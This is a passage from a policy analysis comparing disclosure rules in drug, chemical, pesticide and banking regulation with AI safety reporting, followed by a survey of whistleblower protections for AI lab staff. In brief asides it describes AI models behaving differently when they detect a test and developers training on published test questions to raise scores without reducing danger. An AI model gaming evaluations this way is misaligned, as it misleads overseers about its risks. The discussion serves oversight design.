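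The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled against PTC in January 2020. The company had argued that a general presumption of confidentiality should cover such reports. Allen & Overy explain that PTC instead had to identify a concrete and reasonably foreseeable risk that releasing particular unpublished data would undermine its commercial interests. The court also rejected PTC's argument that a report combining published and unpublished data would give competitors a "roadmap" to a similar drug. The EMA had already withheld the small part it considered confidential, and IPKat (2020) notes that the agency agreed to release the rest only after the drug was on the market.

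This was a hard case for disclosure because a competitor was asking for PTC's report. But the competitor could not simply use it to get its own copy of Translarna approved. EU law protects a new drug's trial data for eight years, and drugs for rare diseases can also get ten years of market exclusivity. Anyone who downloads reports under Policy 0070 must also agree not to use them to seek approval for a product.

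Outsiders had good reason to want to examine the evidence for Translarna. In March 2025 the European Commission declined to renew the drug's authorization, after the EMA concluded that further studies had not confirmed its benefit.

### How chemical law treats secrecy

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals in the United States, such as solvents and flame retardants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must generally protect confidential business information that companies submit under the Act. But the Act denies this protection to health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, even if a study is commercially valuable. These include any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, along with the underlying data. A company can still withhold the parts that would reveal the proportions in a mixture or how it makes the chemical.

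Suppose a company makes a coating from three chemicals, and a study finds liver damage among workers who handled one of them. The EPA can publish the number of workers, their exposure and their test results, but not the mixing ratio or the reaction temperature. The chemical's exact identity is a harder case, because its structure may reveal how the company makes it. A company that withholds the identity must supply a generic name that describes the structure. The public might therefore learn that a "halogenated aromatic amine" damages the liver, but that name would do little to help a worker find out whether a brand-name product contains it.

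For decades companies could easily claim secrecy. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained some information the company had marked confidential. Congress tightened the rules in 2016.

A company now has to claim confidentiality when it submits the information. It must certify that it has kept the information secret, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and that others could not readily reverse engineer the information. For many kinds of information it must also give detailed reasons, called "substantiation" in the law, but some of the most obviously commercial facts, including process details and customers' names, are exempt from this requirement.

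The EPA has 90 days to review nearly every confidentiality claim that would hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. If it rejects a claim, it must wait 30 days before publishing the information, so the company can go to court. If approved, these claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The first claims under the new rules were due to expire in June 2026.

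A doctor or nurse treating a patient can get a chemical's identity much earlier by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, the EPA must provide it before the paperwork is done. The agency must also disclose protected information when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. None of the three American laws on frontier AI has a similar override.

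Another federal law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, requires factories to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release. A company can claim a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but any member of the public can petition the EPA to review the claim. The original Act also set a $25,000 penalty for a frivolous claim. Hattingh observed that the AI bills of 2025 had no such petition procedure.

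Chemical regulators handle information that is dangerous as well as information that is commercially valuable. Large chemical plants must describe their worst possible accident, including how many people it could harm. Neighbors want this information, but terrorists might want it too. Under a 1999 law, people can read the details in federal reading rooms if they show identification. They can take notes but not copies, and each person can look up only ten plants a month. This would be a clumsy way to publish an AI risk report, but it shows that governments can make a document available to the public without posting it online.

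### Pesticides and fracking

Most of the federal pesticide law's disclosure rules survived Monsanto's constitutional challenge. The law makes the methods and results of safety tests on registered pesticides public. It protects manufacturing processes and the identity of "inert" ingredients, which don't kill the pest but may still be harmful. The EPA can disclose even these if it decides that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk.

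The pesticide law also restricts what competitors can do with the data. Anyone who requests a company's test data must affirm that they don't intend to pass it to a foreign or multinational pesticide producer. For ten years, competitors need the owner's permission to use the tests of a new active ingredient to register their own products. For some years after that, they can use the tests if they pay. A farmworker's doctor can therefore read the study without the company losing its investment.

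States regulate the chemicals used in fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas. Texas requires operators to list these chemicals on a public website but lets them withhold trade secrets. The owner of the land under the well, owners of adjacent land and state agencies with a relevant role can challenge a trade secret claim within two years after the operator reports that the well is complete. The state attorney general's office decides the dispute. Doctors and emergency responders can get the withheld information in confidence.

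In Texas, a family living a mile away that draws water from the same aquifer can't bring a challenge, though it may have as much reason to worry as a next-door neighbor. This restriction would be even harder to defend for AI, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could harm people who have never used it. A public right to petition, as in the 1986 Act, fits such risks better, as long as an official can dismiss weak petitions quickly.

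### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A competitor can't make a pill from knowing that 8% of patients felt dizzy, and probably already knows the molecule from the company's patent. Many AI results are just as easy to separate from the methods behind them, but much of METR's best evidence at Anthropic was about the company's methods. PTC's roadmap argument is much stronger for a list of the obstacles holding back a developer's research than it was for a report on one drug. Even so, under the European court's test, Anthropic would have to explain the risk of disclosing particular pieces of information and could not withhold a whole document because parts were sensitive.

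Doctors can test a drug without understanding it very well. They give the pill to half of a large group of patients and a placebo to the rest, then compare how many people in each group get headaches. AI testers can also count a model's failures, but they have less reason to expect the same rate in ordinary use. The training data may have included the test questions, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. So although a doctor seldom needs to know how a pill is made, an AI assessor may need to know how the developer trained the model.

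Drug companies also get temporary protection from competitors in return for disclosure. A patent lasts 20 years from the application date, and the FDA separately gives most drugs with a new active ingredient at least five years of exclusivity. An AI developer usually has neither protection for its most important methods, so it loses more than a drug company does when it publishes one of them.

AI developers have less need than drug companies for exclusive rights to their test results, because competitors can do little with them. A company that makes a generic drug can rely on the original trials because it sells the same molecule, but OpenAI could not show that its own model was safe by citing Anthropic's tests of Claude. Test methods may need more protection, since a good way of testing Claude may also work on GPT. Pesticide law suggests a possible answer, which is to let competitors use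 a method if they share the cost of developing it.

The FDA's access to the full file is harder to replace. When the FDA redacts a manufacturing detail from a rejection letter, its own chemists have read that detail and considered whether it makes the drug unsafe. Perhaps nobody outside the company has read the text that an AI developer redacts from its framework under California's SB 53. The European AI Office has access closer to the FDA's, but it doesn't approve each model before sale. AI developers can release a model without first persuading a regulator that it is safe, so no regulator writes an equivalent of the rejection letter.

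The time limits don't fit AI either. A drug can stay on the market for decades, so doctors can still use trial results that arrive a year late. AI developers may replace a model within months. A report published a year after its tests could describe a model that is no longer in use, and a ten-year secrecy claim would last longer than the model and probably several of its successors.

### What survives

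Registering tests in advance should work at least as well for AI as for medicine. If a developer had to list its planned safety tests publicly before running them, the test in the memo would appear on the list without a result, and outsiders would know to ask about it without seeing the memo. The list would need to give only the purpose of each test and the date by which the developer would report. Developers run many informal tests, so the duty would have to be limited to tests that support a decision about release or internal use.

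Legislators could also copy the way chemical law classifies information. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, disclosure depends on whether the information comes from a health and safety study and, if so, whether publishing it would reveal a process, rather than on whether it is a trade secret, as under SB 53. A similar AI law would make the number of tasks, the score and the state of the safeguards public, even if they had commercial value, but would let the developer withhold its elicitation techniques. There would still be disputes about what counts as a process, as there are for the structures of chemicals.

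California's redaction rules resemble chemical law before 2016, because developers can easily claim trade secrecy and no official routinely checks their claims. The chemical industry's experience suggests that companies will claim too much under such rules, even if most of them are honest. Requiring companies to justify their claims would help, but only if someone reads the justifications. For many claims, the EPA has to review only a sample, which it can do because companies send it the full text. A state attorney general can't do this kind of review without the unredacted documents.

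The 14% figure from the rejection letters is a reason to be wary of summaries that companies write themselves. The FDA had told each company exactly what was wrong, but the public heard about only a small share of it. METR also found a gap, though a much smaller one, between Anthropic's private and public accounts of its acceleration. Assessors should therefore be free to publish their main criticisms in their own words, even when the developer can remove the evidence behind them.

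The rule for doctors would suit a hospital whose AI model has garbled patient records. The hospital could get the developer's detailed error logs by explaining why it needed them and promising to keep them confidential, while the public received a shorter account. But unlike a doctor with a sick patient, the hospital may not know that anything is wrong, so the developer would have to warn it first.

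## Bank supervision: full access for the regulator, selected results for the public

Bank customers, like the hospital, often can't tell that anything is wrong, but they don't have to rely on the bank to warn them. Government examiners can read almost any document in an American bank, and they act on what they find but tell the public very little about it.

### What examiners see

Three federal agencies supervise most U.S. banking: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They assign dedicated teams to the largest banks, and many of these examiners work on site all year. Examiners can read loan files, board minutes and internal audits, and question staff under oath. Congress also lets banks show examiners their lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

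If a bank had a memo like the one about the skipped safety test, an examiner could demand it, including the lawyers' comments. The examiner would then write a formal finding and give the bank a deadline to fix the problem, but depositors would normally hear nothing about it.

The finding would be confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that the term generally covers examination records and correspondence under the bank examination privilege, which agencies can use to resist giving such material to a court. The information belongs to the agency, so the bank can't publish it, even if it is favorable. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for examination reports, Exemption 8, which an agency can use without showing that the contents are commercially valuable.

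Examiners also grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) calls these grades, known as CAMELS ratings, "highly confidential". They cover more than 8,500 institutions.

One reason for the secrecy is that banks may be less frank with regulators if they expect the public to see their individual results. Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* describes the work of the economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, who warn of this risk.

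The other reason is that bad news can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 billion and has $15 billion in cash and $93 billion in loans and bonds. Given time, it can pay everyone. If it has to sell the loans and bonds within a week at 10% below their value, it raises only $83.7 billion, for a total of $98.7 billion with its cash. The last depositors to withdraw lose money, so anyone without deposit insurance has a reason to withdraw early. Publishing a poor rating could trigger those withdrawals.

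AI developers can use the argument about candor but mostly not the one about runs, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when customers read a bad report and leave. The nearest equivalent to a run is an attack on a security gap that the developer hasn't closed yet.

In August 2026 the OCC, a US bank regulator, proposed loosening its rules a little by letting banks share supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). For example, a bank could show it to a US service provider that had signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the proposal would also end the heightened confidentiality of information after 25 years. California's exemption for AI incident reports has no time limit.

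### Results for each bank

The Fed's annual stress test is the main exception to this secrecy. The Fed calculates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary severe recession and publishes the results by name.

In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the 32 banks tested in 2026 would lose a combined $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio, which compares the shareholders' money available to absorb losses with the banks' assets weighted by risk, would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. First Citizens' ratio would fall the lowest, from 11.2% to 6.7%, but stay above the legal minimum of 4.5%. Readers can also compare banks' losses on particular types of loans. For example, Capital One would lose 21.8% of its credit card loans and American Express 9.5%.

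These numbers normally have consequences. A bank must hold a buffer on top of the minimum, based on how far its ratio falls in the test plus a year of planned dividends. For First Citizens the fall is 4.5 percentage points, so the bank would need a ratio of at least 9%, before counting dividends. (The 2026 results are an exception. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, dissented from a plan to freeze the buffers at what Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called "outdated levels".)

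Publishing bad results has not caused the bank runs that secrecy is meant to prevent. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Fed announced that 10 of the 19 banks in its first stress test needed about $75 billion more capital combined. The government had promised to supply whatever the banks couldn't raise from investors, and depositors stayed calm. An AI regulator could similarly announce a flaw together with its fix.

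The Fed does not publish the detailed loan data that banks submit for the stress test, and until recently it also withheld much of the method its models use to project losses from those data. From 2019 it described the models' structure and listed their most important variables. In October 2025 it released the equations, variables and coefficients for its 21 component models with *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to make such disclosure permanent.

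### An exam with the answers published

The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. It will take comments every year on its scenarios and models and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely match the proposals, and the averaging starts in 2028 (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

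Banks had a good legal argument for the change. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter Stress Test NPR* (2026), from a group of financial trade associations, argues that the Fed must publish the models for comment because they impose binding capital requirements and so have the force of law. The Fed also expected outsiders to find mistakes in the models, and banks to plan better once they could predict their own requirements.

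Barr cast the only dissenting vote. In October 2025, he had predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. One of his complaints was that the new mortgage model ignored regional differences in losses. Suppose a model assumes that 2% of all mortgages would be lost in a recession, but the true figure is 1% in one region and 4% in another. If a bank moves $20 billion of lending from the safer region to the riskier one, its true losses in a recession would rise from $200 million to $800 million, while the test would show $400 million in both cases.

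Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key* quotes the Fed's earlier warning that full disclosure would let banks change their results "without materially changing their risk profile." An AI developer that trains on published test questions does much the same thing, since its score improves while its model stays as dangerous as before.

Guynn, in *Dynamism and transparency in stress testing*, replies that "gaming" is too vague a word to justify secrecy. He has a point, because a bank that sells risky loans after reading the model has become safer, which is the test's purpose. A developer that removes dangerous papers from its training data after reading a description of a biological weapons test has also made a real improvement. The problem is when a company improves its score without improving anything else, which is much easier if it has the exact questions or equations than if it has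 only a description of what the test measures.

Timing can also make a test harder to game. The Fed traditionally tested banks' balance sheets as of 31 December and announced the scenario by 15 February, when it was too late to rearrange them. For the 2026 test, it published a draft scenario in October, more than two months before the balance sheet date. It proposed moving that date to 30 September to allow time for public comment. An AI assessor could likewise have the developer submit a fixed version of a model before anyone at the company sees the questions. This protects only one round of testing, though, because the developer can train its next model on those questions.

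Barr also worried that public comment would make the tests steadily easier, since banks would object only to whatever raised their requirements. AI developers would have the same incentive if a regulator asked them to comment on its tests, so the regulator would need comments from people with no product to release.

Barr's preferred alternative, according to Banking Dive, was to separate the stress test from capital requirements. This would weaken the legal case for publishing the models, because the results would no longer be binding. An AI regulator could use both binding and non-binding tests. If failing a test can block a release, the developer should know in advance what the test measures and what counts as failing. If a test only helps examiners decide where to look next, the regulator can keep everything about it secret and change the questions at any time.

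### Plans for failure

Resolution plans, often called living wills, are the other partial exception. Since the financial crisis, the largest banks have had to explain to the Fed and the FDIC how they could fail without destabilizing the rest of the financial system. Each plan has a confidential section and a public one, and the rules prescribe what the public section must contain.

| Subject | Public section | Confidential section |
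|---|---|---|
| Structure | The main subsidiaries, business lines and senior officers | How the subsidiaries depend on each other for money, staff and systems |
| Finances | Assets, liabilities, capital and main sources of funding | How much cash and capital each subsidiary would need as the bank failed |
| Strategy | A high-level account, including the kinds of buyer that might be interested | The detailed steps, the assumptions behind them and the obstacles to a sale |

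The agencies publish letters with their main criticisms. In June 2024 they announced weaknesses in the plans of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, all related to how the banks would wind down their derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The public learned which banks had a problem and roughly what it was, but did not see the banks' calculations.

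The bank supervision approach works better than California's rule for AI safety frameworks, which lets the developer decide what to redact. An AI version might cover what happens if a developer has to withdraw a dangerous model. The public section would name who makes that decision, what would trigger it and how much notice customers would get. A hospital that uses the model for patient records could then plan for losing access to it. The confidential section would explain which systems the developer would shut down and how it would stop a thief from running a stolen copy.

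### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of those bonds. Customers, most of whom had far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered, withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to take out about $100 billion more the day after.

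Examiners had known about the bank's problems for some time. According to the Fed's review of the failure, which Barr led, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. In 2021 examiners had criticized how it planned for a sudden loss of deposits, and in 2022 they rated its governance deficient. The bank was not allowed to tell its depositors or shareholders any of this.

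Secrecy was only part of the problem. The bank's published accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealized losses on its bonds, nearly as much as its capital, and most depositors either didn't read them or didn't worry. The accounts didn't show that examiners doubted whether the managers could handle the risk. If investors had known this in 2021, when the bank could still raise money easily, they might have insisted that it raise more. By late 2022, the same news might instead have started the run a few months early.

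The stress tests would not have helped. The bank had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024, and in the 2022 scenario, interest rates fell, which would have made its bonds more valuable.

The review also found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Because the supervisors' findings were secret, nobody outside could ask why so many were still unresolved. The cause of the failure is still in dispute, and in September 2025 the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said the Fed was reviewing the failure again, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025).

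### What examiners would need at an AI developer

Resident examiners at Anthropic could have compared the public and private versions of its August risk report on the day it came out, instead of twelve weeks later. They also could have gone ahead with a check on how the company divides its compute, which METR had to drop because the company changed its mind. Unlike a voluntary assessor, they would need a statute that let them enter the premises, read any record and question any employee. The statute should also let them order repairs. Otherwise, an examiner could read the memo about the skipped test but couldn't make the company run it. The European AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models, but it has no permanent teams inside the companies.

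Expert staff would be expensive. An examiner has to understand a training run well enough to notice what is missing from the records, and people who can do this could earn far more at the company they examine. Rotating examiners and limiting where they can work afterward help keep them independent. For a year after leaving their agency, senior bank examiners can't take a job at a bank they recently supervised. Because there are so few frontier developers to work for, a similar rule would deter some good candidates unless the agency paid very well.

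Hackers would also target the regulator. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had broken into its email and reached highly sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly stopped sending the OCC some information electronically. A bank can survive the theft of its examination report, but an AI developer can't recover stolen model weights. Examiners should therefore work on the developer's machines, and the agency should never hold a copy of the weights.

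Even a well-equipped regulator can be too close to the companies it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings institutions it oversaw, and Washington Mutual supplied up to about 15% of its revenue. The office found hundreds of problems at Washington Mutual but did little about them before the bank failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the office. If five AI developers shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would supply 20% of its funding. Legislators could avoid this dependence by funding the regulator from general taxes, though the companies could then lobby them to cut its budget.

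Confidentiality makes a weak or captured regulator harder to detect, and the case for keeping findings secret is weaker in AI law than in banking law. The regulator could publish how many findings are unresolved at each developer, and for how long, without describing them. Developers should also be free to tell customers about a finding, which banks are not allowed to do.

When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate why the bank failed and report on how its supervisors performed. An AI law could require the same review after a serious incident. It would be better to require one earlier, for example when a serious finding stays open past its deadline, because the people harmed by an AI model may have no insurance fund to repay them.

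## Employees who disclose secrets to report a danger

Frontier developers have no resident examiners, so their own staff are usually the first to know when a public statement is misleading. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report because Anthropic gave it both. If a developer leaves a result out of both versions, an assessor may never learn of it, but the engineer who ran the test will know. An employee may also know whether a passage redacted as a trade secret describes a valuable method or an embarrassing failure.

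Developers bind their staff to confidentiality and can fire or sue those who break it. Whether the law protects an employee who reports a danger depends mostly on whom she tells and whether she thinks the company broke a law.

### Exit agreements and resignations

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such a clause does little to protect trade secrets, because it also bans criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

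In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They accepted that staff should first raise concerns through a confidential process, if an adequate one existed. But they wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who went public after that process failed.

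Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted a lot of attention, though he did not appear to reveal any trade secrets. Coxon, who had done pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026). Neither company immediately replied to Fortune. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, soon answered that Coxon was correct. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

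David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures." OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

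Both men mostly gave their judgment of the companies. This made it safer for them to speak, but it gave regulators little to investigate, because it is harder to check whether a culture is broken than whether a particular test took place.

### What each law covers

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). They can also include a secret in a court filing made under seal. Disclosure to a lawyer or official must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law," so the immunity doesn't cover employees who report a danger they don't suspect is illegal.

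The immunity doesn't stop an employer from firing the employee, and it doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that the immunity doesn't excuse unauthorized access to the material either. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, but an employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement loses only the chance to recover extra damages and lawyers' fees from her.

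An employee who reports a danger may also have to defend a lawsuit before a court accepts that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset, because the immunity was a defense and the court did not yet have the facts to assess it.

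The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. A company can break the rule by enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or merely by writing one that discourages reports. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over such an agreement, although the SEC knew of no employee the agreement had silenced. The rule also applies to companies that aren't listed. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements violated the rule.

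A misleading statement to investors about a dangerous model might break securities law, though the danger itself doesn't. Anthropic and SpaceX have both published long descriptions of their risks, so their engineers now have more statements they could report to the SEC if any are misleading.

California's SB 53 goes further than either federal rule. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a frontier developer can't punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and may report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

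Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other staff are protected only when they report violations of the Act, and that the line between the two groups is unclear. Robinson, who wrote safety reports, might well have been covered. Coxon worked on pretraining and might not have been, though a pretraining researcher could be the first to see a dangerous new ability. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

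Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. These updates and summaries make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report. The employee may still be identifiable, though, if the report concerns, for example, a test result that only four people saw.

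Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the law also requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

In the EU, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Workers, contractors and former staff can report inside the company or to an authority, and the Commission's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. They can also go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities don't act in time, usually within three months. Under the directive, disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the person meets these conditions and had reason to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

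The EU's whistleblower directive generally doesn't protect employees who report a danger that involves no breach of law. But the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger would often be a breach. The EU's trade secrets directive also excuses people who reveal "misconduct" or "wrongdoing" to protect the general public interest, and those terms may cover legal conduct. These rules would help an engineer fired in San Francisco much less than one fired in Paris.

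Senators introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees who report failures to respond to substantial dangers as well as violations of law, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). An employee could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. If the company retaliated, she could win back her job and receive twice her lost pay. The bill was still in committee in the summer of 2026.

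Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill is mostly sound but might not protect outside evaluators under contract, or employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap is serious because the main American laws on frontier AI are currently state laws.

| Rule | Permitted audience | Subject matter | Does a danger that breaks no law qualify? |
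|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | US officials and lawyers in confidence, or a court under seal | Suspected violations of law | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Possible violations of securities law | No, though misleading investors about it might |
| California SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues | Violations of the Act and dangers from catastrophic risk | Yes, for covered employees |
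| EU whistleblower directive | The employer and authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Breaches of specified EU laws, including the AI Act | Generally no |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Congress, federal officials and supervisors | Violations of law and failures to respond to substantial dangers | Yes |

None of these laws would offer much protection to an American employee who knows that a model garbles patient records but whose company has broken no law. The proposed federal act might protect her if a court considered the danger substantial enough.

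### An engineer with a missing result

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer reads in the company's published risk report that its newest model gives novices little help with making a biological weapon. The report cites a test in which the model completed 4 of 20 steps. She knows that the model completed 14 steps in a later test with better instructions, but the report doesn't mention that test.

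The employee would be safest telling the California Attorney General. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she can reasonably suspect a violation. The federal immunity applies if she reports it in confidence. She should still be protected if the company later shows that it wrote the report in good faith and broke no law, because she needed only a reasonable suspicion.

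She could lose some of this protection if she reported to a different official. SB 53's list doesn't include the state's Office of Emergency Services, although developers send their incident reports there. California's general whistleblower law would cover her if she told that office about a violation, but perhaps not if she reported only a danger. The federal immunity is for disclosures to American officials, so it probably wouldn't cover her if she sent the result to Byrne's committee in the House of Commons.

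SB 53 would protect a covered employee who told the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, but the federal immunity would not. If the company brought a federal trade secret claim, she could answer that she had no duty to keep secret what state law entitled her to report. That argument is good but untested in court, and few engineers would want to be the first to rely on it.

If she told a journalist, neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity would protect her. The journalist could probably publish the result, but the company could fire the engineer and sue her for breach of contract. The company might struggle to prove that the score was a trade secret, since a competitor gains little from learning that the model is dangerous. The instructions that raised the score from 4 to 14 are much more likely to qualify as one. In the EU, she might be able to go public legally if an authority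 had ignored her report.

The American laws don't mention outside assessors, though an assessor seems like a natural person for an employee to tell. The federal immunity covers disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, so it might apply if the assessor passed the result on to the Attorney General. If her company had already agreed to show the assessor this kind of evidence, she would also have its consent, but it would be hard to know how far that consent extends.

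Three safety researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs in a dispute partly about this kind of disclosure. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with people who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR.

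In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Mikita Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Jasmine Wang's case instead concerned access to an executive's email, which she said the company had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked.

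OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. It also denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Outsiders can't judge who is right because OpenAI didn't give its specific reasons. Either way, an employee who read only the public statements would not know what she could safely tell an assessor.

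The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR, but according to Mowshowitz, METR was one of the four organizations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Such rules would be useful at every developer. An access agreement could allow any employee to bring safety evidence to the assessor in confidence, without being punished. This would add little risk for the developer, since the assessor has already promised to keep its secrets.

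### A privilege to protect health and safety

Some lawyers think employees should sometimes be allowed to disclose a secret because it reveals a danger, even if the company broke no law. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of American law that judges often consult, recognizes such a privilege for information relevant to public health or safety. The privilege's limits are uncertain, so an engineer would be unwise to rely on it. A legislature could enact a narrow version.

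The case for disclosing secrets to report a danger is strongest where the law is behind the technology. In the 1990s, an employee of GSK's predecessor who wanted to warn doctors about its unpublished trials of paroxetine might not have found a law that required the company to publish them. Employees of AI companies are often in the same position, because legislators can't write rules about dangers that only people inside the laboratories have seen.

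The case against a broad privilege is that employees make mistakes, and publication can't be undone. Perhaps the engineer's colleagues left out the second test because its questions had leaked into the training data, and nobody told her. If she went to the Attorney General, an expert there could find this out in a few days. If she posted the test online with her instructions, the company would lose a valuable technique, and strangers would learn how to get more help with a weapon.

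Suppose 20 employees a year become convinced that their company is hiding something dangerous, and 4 are right. If all 20 go to a regulator, the regulator wastes some time on 16 false alarms, but if they all publish, 16 companies or teams may lose secrets for no benefit to anyone.

Self-interest is a smaller problem than it seems, because an employee with selfish motives can still be right about a danger. She might exaggerate to get revenge on a manager or to help a rival she is about to join. But the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases to attract people who want money, and then checks what they tell it. Legislators could deal with the worst cases by refusing the privilege to anyone who sells a secret or gives it to a competitor.

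The best first step would be to extend the federal immunity to employees who report serious dangers even when no law is broken, as long as they report in confidence to an official or an approved assessor. This would also close the gap between the federal immunity and SB 53. The remaining risks are that the recipient leaks the secret or does nothing.

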